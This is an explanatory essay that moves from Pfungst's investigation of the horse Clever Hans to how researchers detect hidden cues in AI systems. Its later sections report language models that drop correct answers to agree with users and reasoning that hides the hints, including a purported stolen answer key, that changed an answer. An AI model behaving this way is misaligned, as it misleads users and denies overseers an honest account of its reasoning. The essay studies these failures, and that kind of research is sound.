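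Earlier researchers had tested such methods on simple facts. For example, the described model reads a text that mentions the United States, and the describing model has to name the country's currency from the described model's activations. Li and colleagues began with a partial-input test, in which they gave the describing model the original text and the question but no activations.

| Models (about 8 billion parameters each) | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only, no activations |
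|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 describing itself | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral describing itself | 61% | 27% | 68% |

These are averages over six kinds of fact. Access to the activations gave no advantage overall, so a good score on this task isn't evidence that the describing model has learned anything about the other model beyond the text that model was reading. Li and colleagues also trained a separate model to reconstruct the original text from the activations, and an ordinary model that answered from the reconstruction did about as well as LIT. So LIT could be inferring which country the text mentioned and then supplying the currency from its own memory.

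The two explanations are hard to separate when both models have learned the same facts, such as that the currency is the dollar. Matuschka and von Osten were in the same position, since both knew that the answer was 49. Li and colleagues therefore gave the two models different information. They invented people with six attributes each, such as a country of origin, a favourite food and a favourite sport, and trained the described model on made-up biographies and interviews. The describing model was never given these texts.

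They did this in three versions. In the first, the attributes suited the person's name, so a stereotype would often give the right answer. In the second, they shuffled the attributes among the people. In the third, both the names and the attributes were fantasy words. The table gives Llama's average accuracy over the six attributes, calculated from the published scores.

| Version | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
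|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes suit the name | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Shuffled attributes | 4% | 12% | 1% |
| Fantasy names and attributes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LIT named the right country 72 per cent of the time in the first version, but only 3 per cent of the time once the countries no longer suited the names. Patchscopes held up slightly better on shuffled sports and games, but its scoring is generous. It produces an answer for each layer of the describing model, and only one has to be correct, so it can easily name a common sport by luck.

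The collapse alone is open to the usual objection to a blind test, since the activations that the researchers used might not have contained the relevant facts. The wrong answers are more informative. When the described model had learned the shuffled attributes, the describing model's answers agreed better with the original attributes than with the shuffled ones. For example, if the described model has learned that Giulia Conti comes from Peru, the describing model, given those activations, will more often answer Italy than Peru. Nothing in the biographies linked her to Italy, so that answer must come from the describing model's own associations with the name.

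Li and colleagues then reversed the arrangement. They trained the describing model on the fantasy people and used it to read an ordinary Llama model that had not been trained on them. Because the Llama model had no information about these people, a faithful description of it would contain no correct attributes. LIT still gave the right answer 12 to 45 per cent of the time, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes 24 to 50 per cent.

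Some of this is guessing, because each attribute had at most ten possible values in this part of the study. But only the describing model had been trained on those values. In a related test, where both models had been trained, LIT averaged 24 per cent over the six attributes and Patchscopes 35. When the described model had not been trained, they averaged 27 and 37. The comparison is rough, since the first pair of figures comes from people held out of the training data, but there is no sign that the methods did better when the described model contained the knowledge they were supposed to read.

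These results concern small models, older methods and mostly question-answering, and Li and colleagues do not say that verbalization is useless. They propose a stricter test that uses questions the two models would answer differently. If the describing model changes its answer when it receives the other model's activations, it is probably reading them.

### Descriptions that only have to identify

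A newer method includes a check on its own descriptions. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced *natural language autoencoders* in 2026, in a paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. The method uses two adapted copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a few short English phrases. The other, the reconstructor, sees only those phrases and has to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The developers measure success as the share of variation that survives the round trip:

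share explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and ignoring the description altogether scores 0. For three Claude models the figure was between about 0.6 and 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld argued in October 2026 that a high score shows only that the description identifies the activation, not that it correctly describes what the activation does. They imagine a description whose first part says that the state appears with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and whose second part says that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the reconstructor can identify the activation from the first part alone, the second can be true, false or absent without much effect on the score. They cite Pfungst for the comparison: "Reconstruction success plays the role of Hans's correct answers".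 Both show that the result was right, but not how it was produced.

An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gives this some support. They deleted individual claims from the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim did more damage on average than deleting a false one, as it should if the check is useful. But false claims related to the text also mattered more than unrelated ones, so a claim can help the reconstruction somewhat by being nearly right. The trends were noisy, and the rate of invented details did not fall during training. All the claims they tested were about the text the model had read, and none was about what the model was doing with it, which is what people most want to know.

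The method's developers anticipated much of this. Šekrst and Geld report that the developers warn that the descriptions contain inventions, advise readers to look for recurring themes instead of trusting single claims, and treat the descriptions as hypotheses to check by other means. The developers also have results that are hard to explain if the verbalizer merely restates the input. Descriptions of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that it was treating an English-speaking user as Russian, although nothing in the prompt pointed that way. This led the developers to faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated but not the answers. In another case, the model was writing a rhyming couplet, and the description at the end of the first line mentioned a plan to end the second with "rabbit". The developers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, rebuilt the activation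 from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then ended the second line with "mouse" about half the time.

The rhyme experiment is close to a conflict test, because the edited description and the model's original state point to different words, and the output shows which one prevails. It is good evidence that the word "rabbit" corresponded to something that affects the choice of rhyme. Šekrst and Geld accept this but say that it does not establish the rest of the description. A state that makes "rabbit" more likely might be a plan or only a bias towards certain sounds, and changing it would have the same effect either way.

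They add that independent checks are missing where people most need them, for instance when a model may have a hidden goal or has detected a test. This seems too strong, because their own remedy is to edit the doubtful phrase, rebuild the activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the phrase predicts. Anyone with access to the model's activations can do that for a suspected hidden goal as well as for a rhyme. The result may not settle whether "goal" is the right word, but it can refute a description that predicts the wrong behaviour.

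The test that Li and colleagues used would address a different weakness, which is that the verbalizer starts as a copy of the model it describes and so shares nearly all its knowledge and probably many of its mistakes. After training the verbalizer, researchers could teach the described model something that contradicts what both had learned, such as a different capital for a country. A description that gives the new capital would have to come from the activations, while one that gives the old capital would probably come from the verbalizer's memory.

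## Finding the cue and producing it on purpose

When Pfungst and Stumpf each thought of a different number, Hans's answer showed which man he was following, but not what that man did to make him stop. Blind trials do not show this either, so Pfungst still had to find the signal and then show that it could produce the performance by itself.

Pfungst began by working out when Hans got the signal. Von Osten believed the horse could hear questions he spoke only in his head. When von Osten closed his mouth and nose, or otherwise blocked the sound, Hans got 19 of 20 questions wrong. When he left the sound a way out, Hans got all 28 right. Pfungst repeated these tests and got some correct answers even with the sound supposedly blocked. Hans also did just as well when Pfungst did not ask the question at all, even in his head. The signal therefore had to come later, while Hans was tapping. Pfungst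 attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion, presumably because von Osten moved differently when he expected the horse to fail.

Pfungst then fitted Hans with blinders 15 centimetres square. Hans answered correctly in two of the 35 trials in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89 per cent of the 56 in which he could. The other 11 trials were uncertain, because Hans struggled so hard to look round the blinders. With an earlier, smaller pair, 39 of 108 trials had been uncertain, and Hans got 72 per cent of those right. Von Osten counted uncertain trials as ones in which the horse could not see, which raised Hans's score without sight to 53 per cent and would have made it seem that he had little need of his eyes.

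### The nod and the jerk

Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten bent his head and trunk slightly forward, and Hans put out his right foot and began to tap. When the horse reached the right number, von Osten's head jerked slightly upward, and Hans swung his foot back to its starting position. Von Osten then straightened up completely. If a questioner stayed a little bent after the jerk, Hans added one more tap with his left foot.

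Questioners leaned forward simply to watch the hoof and count the taps. The jerk had a different cause, which Pfungst found by studying his own state of mind. He had been getting right answers from Hans before he knew how he was doing it. He found that besides knowing the number, he had to follow the count and wait tensely for the last tap, and his head jerked when the tension broke. When he tried for 10 with little concentration, Hans tapped 13 and then 12. When he concentrated hard, the tension broke too early and Hans stopped at 8. With moderate concentration, Hans tapped 10.

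Von Osten's movements were the smallest and hard to pick out, because he was lively and constantly walked about, but his wide hat brim made them look about half as large again. Schillings, Count zu Castell, Count Matuschka and a frequent visitor named Hahn all made the same movements more visibly. People who got poor results from Hans often jerked too early or too late, or did not move at all.

The movements also explained details of the horse's errors. Hans was supposed to answer "zero" by shaking his head, and he did so when the questioner turned his own head slightly from side to side. In the blind trials with numerals, a questioner holding a card showing a zero expected taps and bent forward to count them, so Hans always tapped.

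### Two stop-watches

Some people suggested that the questioner relaxed because he had seen the horse stop. To find out which came first, Pfungst used two observers, each with a watch that measured fifths of a second. Both started their watches at an agreed tap, usually the third. One stopped his watch when he saw the questioner's head jerk, and the other when he saw Hans draw back his foot. Von Osten and Schillings did not know that anyone was timing them. The observers exchanged watches and roles, and later measured their own reaction times in the laboratory, which differed by no more than a tenth of a second.

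The counts in the table are calculated from Pfungst's percentages and numbers of trials, combining the different observers.

| Questioner | Trials | Head moved first | Same time | Foot moved first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfungst | 28 | 27 | 1 | 0 |
| Schillings | 58 | 52 | 4 | 2 |
| Von Osten, first series | 51 | 25 | 9 | 17 |
| Von Osten, second series | 59 | 37 | 13 | 9 |

The results for Pfungst and Schillings are clear, but those for von Osten, the horse's trainer, are much poorer. Stumpf's first eight measurements of him were all reversed. Pfungst argued that von Osten's jerk was so slight that the observers needed practice to see it in time. He pointed out that every observer did better in the second series, and he treated that series as the true standard. He expected a third series to match the results for the other two men, but von Osten refused to take part.

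This explanation is plausible. On average, the observers recorded the foot movement 0.45 seconds after the head jerk, so an observer who noticed the jerk half a second late would record the wrong order. But Pfungst decided which series to trust after seeing both. He also left out 13 trials, across all the questioners, in which Hans answered correctly and the observer saw no jerk. The observers must also have known which order the theory required. When Pfungst himself timed von Osten in the second series, he recorded no contrary cases in 17 trials, whereas Stumpf recorded six in 27.

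Pfungst did not need to discard the first series. Over all 110 measurements of von Osten, the head moved first 62 times and the foot 26 times. If the order were random, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand such sets, although the measurements were not fully independent. The measurements of von Osten support the expected order, head before foot, but less strongly than those of the others.

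Even perfect timing could not have shown that the man's movement caused the horse to stop. If the horse could count, both would finish at eight, and the man may well relax slightly before the horse has put its foot back. To show that the movement was the cause, Pfungst had to make it before or after the horse reached the correct number.

### Stooping without a question

Pfungst wrote that "artificial synthesis became the test of the correctness of analytical observation". He worked out what the signal was, then gave it on purpose to check that he was right.

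Hans did nothing while Pfungst stood upright, whatever Pfungst said. When Pfungst stooped, Hans began to tap, whether or not anyone had asked a question. Hans even began when Pfungst bent down to write a note. Lowering only the head was enough in 29 of 30 trials. When told to tap 13, Hans went on to 20, because Pfungst stayed bent until he had counted 20. When asked to add 3 and 4, Hans tapped 14 for the same reason. Pfungst ran 26 trials of this kind, with similar results.

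In these conflict tests, the correct answer to the question differs from the answer cued by the movement. A horse that could count but liked to have its answer confirmed might have hesitated at 13.

Pfungst could also produce the mannerisms that people had taken for signs of thought. If he jerked his head just after a tap, when the foot was rising again, the foot changed direction in mid-air and Hans seemed unsure of his answer. If he jerked slightly later, Hans checked his foot on the way down, as though he had caught himself about to make a mistake. A still later jerk produced one tap too many, and an early one produced one too few. Visitors had also thought it intelligent that Hans tapped faster for large numbers. Von Osten leaned further forward for large numbers, and Pfungst found that the lean set the speed. Ten taps took 5.2 seconds when he leaned forward by about 20 degrees and 4.4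 seconds at the deepest bend, about 100 degrees. When he bent lower halfway through a count, Hans sped up in 31 of 34 trials.

An upward movement of the head, an arm or the whole body stopped the tapping, and so did a raised placard. Finding what had no effect was just as useful. Sideways movements did not stop it, and neither did a hand going into the pocket with the carrots, which newspaper readers had suspected. Schillings had once tried to distract Hans with various movements, but they were the wrong ones, and when they failed he concluded that the horse was not using his eyes. When Pfungst increased the distance between the questioner and the horse, Hans remained accurate up to three and a half metres and got nothing right beyond four and a half. Von Osten, who did most of these trials, thought they were testing the horse's hearing.

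When Hans had to fetch a coloured cloth from a row on the ground, he relied on a different signal from the head jerk. Von Osten faced the cloth he wanted, and the horse walked in that direction. Hans's mistakes therefore tended to be neighbouring cloths, which made up 73 per cent of his 63 errors with von Osten. If the cloths lay in heaps, so that a questioner could face a heap but not a single cloth, Hans went to the right heap and brought the wrong cloth. He also responded to calls such as "Wrong!" by moving on to the next cloth, and von Osten's score rose from 37 to 54 per cent when Pfungst included the trials with calls. Pfungst once turned his back on a row of six cloths and used three calls to steer Hans from the yellow one to the orange one.

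### Pfungst plays the horse

From November 1904, Pfungst repeated the experiments at the Psychological Institute with himself in the horse's place. A volunteer stood on his right and concentrated on a number. Pfungst tapped with his hand and stopped when he thought he saw a signal. He tested 25 people, including children of five and six, and none of them knew what he was looking for.

All but two people made the movement. It was usually less than a millimetre and reached one or two millimetres in only a very few cases. The two exceptions were scientists who, according to Pfungst, always thought in very abstract terms. One of them had also tried repeatedly to get an answer from Hans, without success.

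The direction of the movement depended on how the person was standing. People who began with their heads bowed jerked them up, those who began with their heads tilted back usually moved them forward, and those who leaned right moved left. Pfungst concluded that when mental tension ends, the muscles relax and the head moves towards the position that takes the least effort. Hans's questioners jerked upward because they had been bending down to look at his foot.

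Pfungst took the horse's place himself, so when an answer was wrong he could compare his own notes with the volunteer's. In one trial he stopped tapping at 3 and wrote that he had seen a slight jerk. The volunteer had been thinking of 4 and wrote separately that he had been too tense to get beyond 3. With some people, Pfungst could also tell how they had mentally divided a number, such as 12 into 5, 5 and 2, because they made a smaller jerk at the end of each part.

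In another series, 12 people thought of words such as "up", "left" or "no", choosing each time from four or six words or thinking of nothing. Pfungst named the word correctly in 73 per cent of 350 trials, and in 90 to 100 per cent with the people who were easiest to read. Guessing would have been right at most a quarter of the time. People looked very slightly upward for "up" and nodded for "yes", and they found these movements hard to suppress even after he had pointed them out.

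In September, Busch had watched for a sign and seen none, but he had not known where to look. After weeks of practice, Pfungst could detect movements of less than a millimetre.

Pfungst also changed people's involuntary cues without their noticing. He asked one man to think of "left" or "right" and said he would show his own guess by raising his arm for "left" and lowering it for "right", and he invented a reason for doing so. At first the man's eyes moved left and right. After the seventh trial they moved up for "left" and down for "right" nearly every time. Pfungst thought something similar had happened with Hans, whose questioners signalled "zero" and "no" with a small copy of the horse's own head movement rather than the gestures people naturally make.

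### A tag in the corner of the picture

Researchers who suspect that a model relies on an unintended cue can follow the same steps. They look for the part of the input that goes with the answer, remove it, and then put it where it does not belong. The best-known example is *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which studied two programs trained to recognise 20 kinds of object in PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs. One was a neural network and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of program that summarises small patches of the picture and computes a weighted sum from the result. They were almost equally good at finding horses, with average precision of 81.6 per cent for the network and 80.5 per cent for the Fisher vector classifier.

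The researchers made a heatmap for each decision with a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It takes the program's score for "horse" and works backward, dividing the score among the features that produced it and finally among the pixels:

R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = *f*(**x**)

Here *f*(**x**) is the score for picture **x**, and each R is one pixel's share of that score. The large shares were on the horse and its rider for the neural network, but on a small copyright tag in the bottom left corner for the older classifier.

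About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the collection's images were gathered automatically from the photo site Flickr, where pictures of horses very often had one. The organisers and participants of the competition based on this collection overlooked the tags for years. The tags did not lower the scores, because the test pictures had them too.

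A heatmap shows where to look for the cue, as watching von Osten did, but it doesn't prove that the classifier relies on it. So Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the tag out of a horse picture. The older classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's decision hardly changed. They then pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, and the older classifier called it a horse. Pasting in the tag corresponds to Pfungst's stooping when nobody had asked a question.

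Four fifths of the horse pictures lacked the tag, so it cannot explain the classifier's results on them. To see what else the classifier used, the researchers grouped the heatmaps with SpRAy, the tool that Delzer and Bender later tested. They found four patterns: a horse with its rider, a tag in an upright picture, a tag in a wide picture, and the hurdles of a riding competition.

The neural network also used shortcuts. SpRAy revealed that it recognised some aeroplanes by the plain blue borders of their pictures. The researchers had added these borders to make the pictures square, by repeating the pixels at the edge. When they filled the borders differently, the network's output changed markedly. Neural networks can also rely on the tag. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes a different network, VGG16, trained on the same collection. A heatmap for one horse picture showed that the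 tag had high relevance.

Heatmaps can also miss a cue. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) point out that heatmaps may not reveal when a model depends on an object's size or position or on a picture's overall colours. Nor can a heatmap highlight something that is missing. If every healthy patient's X-ray lacked a label, no pixel could show that the model was using its absence. Bender and colleagues instead generate a slightly altered picture that changes the model's answer, and a person or another program judges whether the relevant feature has changed. For one of their datasets, they added a copyright tag to photographs of faces and made its opacity correlate with smiling. If the alteration that turns "smiling" into "not smiling" fades the tag and leaves the mouth unchanged, the model was using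 the tag.

### Coughs and search tags

Nobody knows in advance how far a model relies on a cue that comes from the data. Researchers therefore also add a *planted cue*, whose form and location they know. They can then see whether the model picks it up and whether their methods for finding cues work.

In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) used recordings of people speaking in happy, angry, sad or neutral voices. They added a cough at a random point in every happy recording and in no others. A model trained on the original recordings picked out the happy ones with an AUC of 0.761. With the coughs added, the AUC rose to 0.943.

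Since only the coughs had changed, they must account for the higher score. The score does not show whether the model still used the voices. It might have used both the voices and the coughs, or it might have used only the coughs and failed to detect some of them. Moving the coughs to the sad recordings in the test set would help distinguish these possibilities. If the model then labeled the coughing sad speakers happy, it would be relying mainly on the coughs.

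The planted cough was used to test a method for finding the important moments in a recording. The method blanks out random stretches thousands of times and estimates from the changes in the model's score how much each tenth of a second matters. Bolaños and colleagues had first checked it on sounds whose position they knew. When a model had to detect the word "little", the method placed the important moments almost perfectly within that word. A common alternative check measures how far the score falls when the supposedly important parts are removed. This check proved unreliable. For drum sounds, it gave the highest rating to the approach that had been worst at locating the drum.

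A planted cue can also change how a model reaches an answer. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. The model could search the web or run a computer program, and the researchers rewarded it for each correct final answer. Each training run used a different irrelevant tag, which the researchers added to all the factual questions. These questions usually call for a search. One tag looked like a reference number from a web index.

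They then put the tag on mathematics problems, which do not require a search. On a set of school problems, the model searched 0.9 per cent of the time without the web-index tag and 40.1 per cent of the time with it. For a model trained without tags, the two rates differed by only 1.4 points. The tagged model could ignore what it found and still solve the problem, so its accuracy barely fell, from 84.4 to 83.0 per cent, and anyone checking only the final answers would have missed the effect.

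Tags that suggested computer code had little effect when the researchers put them on the mathematics problems in training. Yang and colleagues think this is because the model never got better at those problems. Its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45 to 75 per cent during training, but on mathematics it stayed between 45 and 50. If they are right, the model associates a cue only with a tool it has learned to use well. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from one task the model learned and one it did not, and the two differ in many other ways.

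The tag's meaning also mattered. When the researchers put the code tags on factual questions, which the model did learn, unnecessary searches rose by at most 3.5 points. So the web-index tag was irrelevant to the problem but not arbitrary, because it already suggested searching.

Yang and colleagues also varied the share of tagged questions that were factual. The tag this time was an instruction about the format of the answer. When 80 per cent or more of the tagged questions were factual, the tag raised searching on the harder mathematics problems by 12 to 22 points. At 70 per cent or less, the increase was at most about two points. This suggests a threshold between 70 and 80 per cent, but each setting had only one training run, and another run might put it elsewhere. In a further experiment, a second model judged whether each use of a tool was necessary, and the trained model lost half a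 point of reward for each unnecessary use. With this penalty, the extra searching almost disappeared.

### Separating the gain from the loss

A higher score on a test that contains the planted cue could mean that the model has become better at the task or that it is using the cue. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Of Chains and Gains*, distinguished these explanations by reversing the cue. Their models look at a photograph, write out some reasoning, and rate the photograph's technical quality. In training, a model gets a reward when its rating is close to the average human rating.

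The researchers added text to each prompt and left the pictures unchanged. In one experiment the text was a neutral sentence that appeared either eight times or once. For one model, the long version went with good pictures and the short version with bad ones in about 90 per cent of the training examples. A control model was trained on the same pictures and texts, but the researchers shuffled the texts so that their length gave no information about picture quality.

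They tested both models with the text aligned as in the first model's training, reversed, or removed. The scores are rank correlations with people's ratings, where 1 means the model puts the pictures in the same order as people do, 0 means no relation, and −1 means exactly the reverse order.

| Text at test time | Model trained with the cue | Control model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 0.891 | 0.822 | +0.069 |
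| Reversed | 0.594 | 0.825 | −0.231 |
| Removed | 0.827 | 0.823 | +0.004 |

If the first model had become better at judging pictures, it would have kept its lead when the researchers reversed the text. Instead, a lead of 0.069 became a deficit of 0.231. Li, Zhu and colleagues measure reliance on the cue by subtracting the second difference from the first:

I = 0.069 − (−0.231) = 0.300

A model that ignored the text would get an I of about zero. Here the gain accounts for less than a quarter of the total, probably in part because the control model already ranked the pictures well, which left little room for improvement and much more for decline. An experimenter who saw only the aligned test would have found a small improvement and not known how much the model had come to depend on prompt length.

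The last row shows that without any added text, the first model did as well as the control, so it could still judge pictures after learning the shortcut. But when the text was there, it strongly affected the model's ratings. On a scale from 1 to 5, the same picture scored on average 0.59 points higher with the long text than with the short one.

The other planted texts gave a range of results.

| Planted text | Lead when aligned | Lead when reversed | Lead when removed |
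|---|---|---|---|
| The letter A or B | +0.025 | −0.020 | +0.003 |
| "Good" or "bad" source | +0.058 | −0.846 | −0.040 |
| A preliminary rating of 4.5 or 1.5 | +0.064 | −0.828 | −0.060 |

The leads in the aligned test are all small and similar, but reversing the text separates the cues clearly. With the letters, the model's ranking was only slightly worse than the control's, while with the other two cues, its correlation with people's ratings fell to about zero. These models also did somewhat worse than the control when the researchers removed the text. Training may have made them worse at judging the pictures, or they may have done worse simply because they were trained with text present.

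Before any of this training, the model already followed the preliminary ratings, scoring 0.823 when they were aligned and −0.315 when they were reversed. Without this control, an experimenter might have attributed the whole effect to the training. Training with shuffled ratings made the model ignore them almost completely.

### Shape against texture

An experimenter can reverse a cue so that it conflicts with the intended one, or remove it so that only the intended one is left. The two designs can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model, which has caused a long dispute about how image classifiers recognise objects.

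In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues tested classifiers on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. Many networks classified that picture as an elephant. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises the finding as a preference for texture over overall shape in convolutional networks, the standard type in 2019, when trained on the large ImageNet collection. But in 2025, researchers who suppressed one feature at a time, instead of setting two against each other, disputed this bias.

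An example shows how both results could be correct. Suppose a network gives 4 points for an animal's shape and 5 for its texture, and names the animal with the most points if it has at least 3. A cat in an ordinary photograph gets 9. In the mixed picture, the cat gets 4 for its shape and the elephant gets 5 for its skin, so the network always answers "elephant" and seems to rely only on texture. If the experimenter instead removes the texture from a photograph of a cat, the cat still has 4 points, and removing the shape leaves 5. The network answers "cat" both times. The suppression test therefore finds no dependence on either feature, because each is enough without the other.

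Putting cues in conflict therefore shows which one prevails, even if only by a very small margin. Experimenters can measure how well the network performs without a cue by suppressing it. Hans, too, ignored Stumpf's number while Pfungst was competing with Stumpf, but tapped it after Pfungst had walked away.

Both the pictures and the scoring can add to the disagreement. An artificial texture may cover the whole picture and be stronger than any texture in a photograph. Blurring a picture to hide its texture also softens the outlines, so either change might cause a fall in accuracy. If an experimenter counts only answers that match one of the two objects, a network that names neither in most pictures can still appear strongly biased because of the few that remain.

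Park and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same classifiers. They laid artificial textures over small photographs of ten kinds of object and varied how often the texture matched the object during training. They used seven fixed methods of turning a picture into numbers and trained only a simple classifier on top of each. The table gives averages over the seven methods. Random guessing would score 10 per cent.

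| Texture matched the object in training | Conflict: chose the object | Conflict: chose the texture | Texture removed: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no information) | 57% | 5% | 66% |
| 75% | 45% | 29% | 63% |
| 100% | 11% | 86% | 36% |

From the first row to the second, the classifiers chose the texture almost six times as often, but their accuracy without it fell by only three points. A researcher using conflict pictures would therefore report a growing texture bias, while one using suppression would report almost no change. In the last row, both tests detect a problem, though the classifiers could still identify many objects without the texture.

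The researchers assigned an overlay pattern to each class instead of using the natural textures of fur or skin, so the experiment cannot show what the networks of 2019 were using. It does suggest that a preference for texture depends heavily on training. Park and colleagues also trained two complete networks from scratch. When the texture gave no information during training, the networks chose the object in about 30 per cent of conflict pictures and the texture in 7 per cent. After one more pass through training pictures in which the texture strongly predicted the class, they chose the object in 5 per cent and the texture in 83 per cent.

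## Testing language models when the questioner gives the answer away

A person who tests a language model by talking to it can give the answer away in any message by suggesting an answer, stating an opinion, objecting to a mistake, or revealing that the exchange is a test. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) calls it the "Clever Hans effect" when someone who knows the solution keeps prompting a model until it gives that solution. The model only guesses, and the person steers it, perhaps without meaning to.

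Language models are easier to test for this than horses, because a tester can restart a conversation from the same point as often as needed and change one line each time.

### Suggesting an answer

In the basic test, the model answers a question, and the tester then asks it again with an added line such as "I think the answer is B." The suggested option is right in some trials and wrong in others. A model that adopts the suggestion in both cases is following the tester, while one that adopts only the right suggestions must have some way of telling which are right.

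Models also change their answers for no particular reason, because they usually choose their words partly at random. The tester therefore needs a matched control, which is the same conversation without the suggestion:

net switch rate = share of answers that change after the suggestion − share that change on plain repetition

Here is an example with invented numbers. A model answers 1,000 four-option questions and gets 700 right.

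| What the user adds before asking again | Right answers abandoned, of 700 | Wrong answers corrected, of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35 (5%) | 30 (10%) |
| A wrong suggestion | 245 (35%) | Not tested |
| The right suggestion | Not tested | 195 (65%) |

The net switch rate is 30 percentage points for wrong suggestions and 55 for right ones. If a user who knows the answers suggests the right one only after the model makes a mistake, the score rises from 70 to 89.5 per cent. Repeating every question without comment would have left it at 69.5 per cent. The user would probably remember the model working out the answers with a little encouragement.

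Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 replays on eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each with a control that deleted only the user's line. On longer arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed as many as 26 per cent of its answers even without the user's line. A researcher who didn't subtract this control rate would have wrongly attributed those changes to the user.

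In *Wavering Oracles*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) compared right and wrong suggestions on 600 four-option questions (555 for some models). They suggested a wrong option when the model had answered correctly and the right option when it had not. The ten models they tested are mostly old or small, but the results show how differently models can behave.

| Model | Right answers abandoned after a wrong suggestion | Wrong answers corrected after the right suggestion |
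|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 79.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.9% | 31.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.6% | 99.8% |
| Gemma3-4B | 49.9% | 35.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 100% | 100% |

SmolLM3-3B accepted every suggestion. It got 68.5 per cent right by itself, but a user who corrected its mistakes would have seen a perfect score, and one who suggested wrong options would have made it abandon every right answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku would have scored almost as well with the user who corrected its mistakes. Only the wrong suggestions show that these corrected answers are weak evidence of what the model knows.

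These are raw rates. That makes little difference for Gemma3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, because each gave the same first answer to more than 99 per cent of the questions on three separate attempts.

### Whether the model mentions the hint

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. When a hint changes a model's answer, a tester can therefore check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. If it doesn't, the reasoning will mislead anyone who reads it to learn why the model gave that answer.

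Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority. The models' answers changed, but their explanations did not mention the biasing features. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, published by Anthropic researchers in 2025, applied the test to models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

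Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are public, including DeepSeek-R1, and 498 multiple-choice questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong option. He counted a hint as influential if the model chose that option with the hint and a different one without it. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint. The middle column shows percentages calculated from his counts, out of 5,976 runs for each hint.

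| Where the hint claimed to come from | Answers that moved to the hinted option | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 (54%) | 79.4% |
| The automatic grader's expected answer | 2,829 (47%) | 77.7% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 2,034 (34%) | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's data tags | 1,531 (26%) | 69.9% |
| The model's own answer in an earlier conversation | 650 (11%) | 35.5% |

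Across all cases, the models acknowledged the hint 69.7 per cent of the time on average, with a range from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, nearly twice its figure in the Anthropic study. This doesn't show that the model improved, because Young's hints were more explicit, the judging was different, and the company serving the model may have updated it.

The method of judging alone can change the result considerably. Young also used a second method, which searched the reasoning for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of models. It gave 82.6 per cent overall and 97.3 per cent for the professor's opinion, compared with 53.9 per cent for the professor's opinion when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge. A model can mention the professor without admitting that his opinion decided its answer, and the two methods treat such cases differently.

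Young also asked each question only once without a hint, so he could not subtract the answers that would have changed anyway. His sixth hint gives a rough estimate of their number. It added no text and only moved the wrong option to first place, and 186 answers, or 3 per cent, switched to that option. If all of these switches were due to chance, and chance produced as many under every other hint, the 650 cases in the last row would include 186 in which the hint had no effect and an honest account of the reasoning need not mention it. Without them, the acknowledgment rate would rise from 35.5 to about 50 per cent. For the stolen answer key it would rise only from 79 to 84. The lowest figure in the table is therefore also the least reliable, although the models would still have failed to acknowledge many hints.

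Readers who see only the final answer are much less likely to see the hint mentioned. In a cruder count based on keywords, the hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts and 28.6 per cent of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 per cent of its reasoning texts and none of its final answers.

A test with only wrong hints can also overstate how often a model reports the hints it is given. Young describes work by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6 per cent of harmful hints on logical puzzles but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. Reading the model's reasoning would therefore have been a poor way to detect the helpful hints, which are the ones that inflate a score. Comparing the answers with and without the hint does not depend on the model reporting it.

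### When a user's opinion is evidence

A user can also give the answer away by stating an opinion. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) kept the questions the same and added only a user's mistaken belief about the answer. The models agreed with the mistake 63.7 per cent of the time on average, with rates for individual models ranging from 46.6 to 95.1 per cent.

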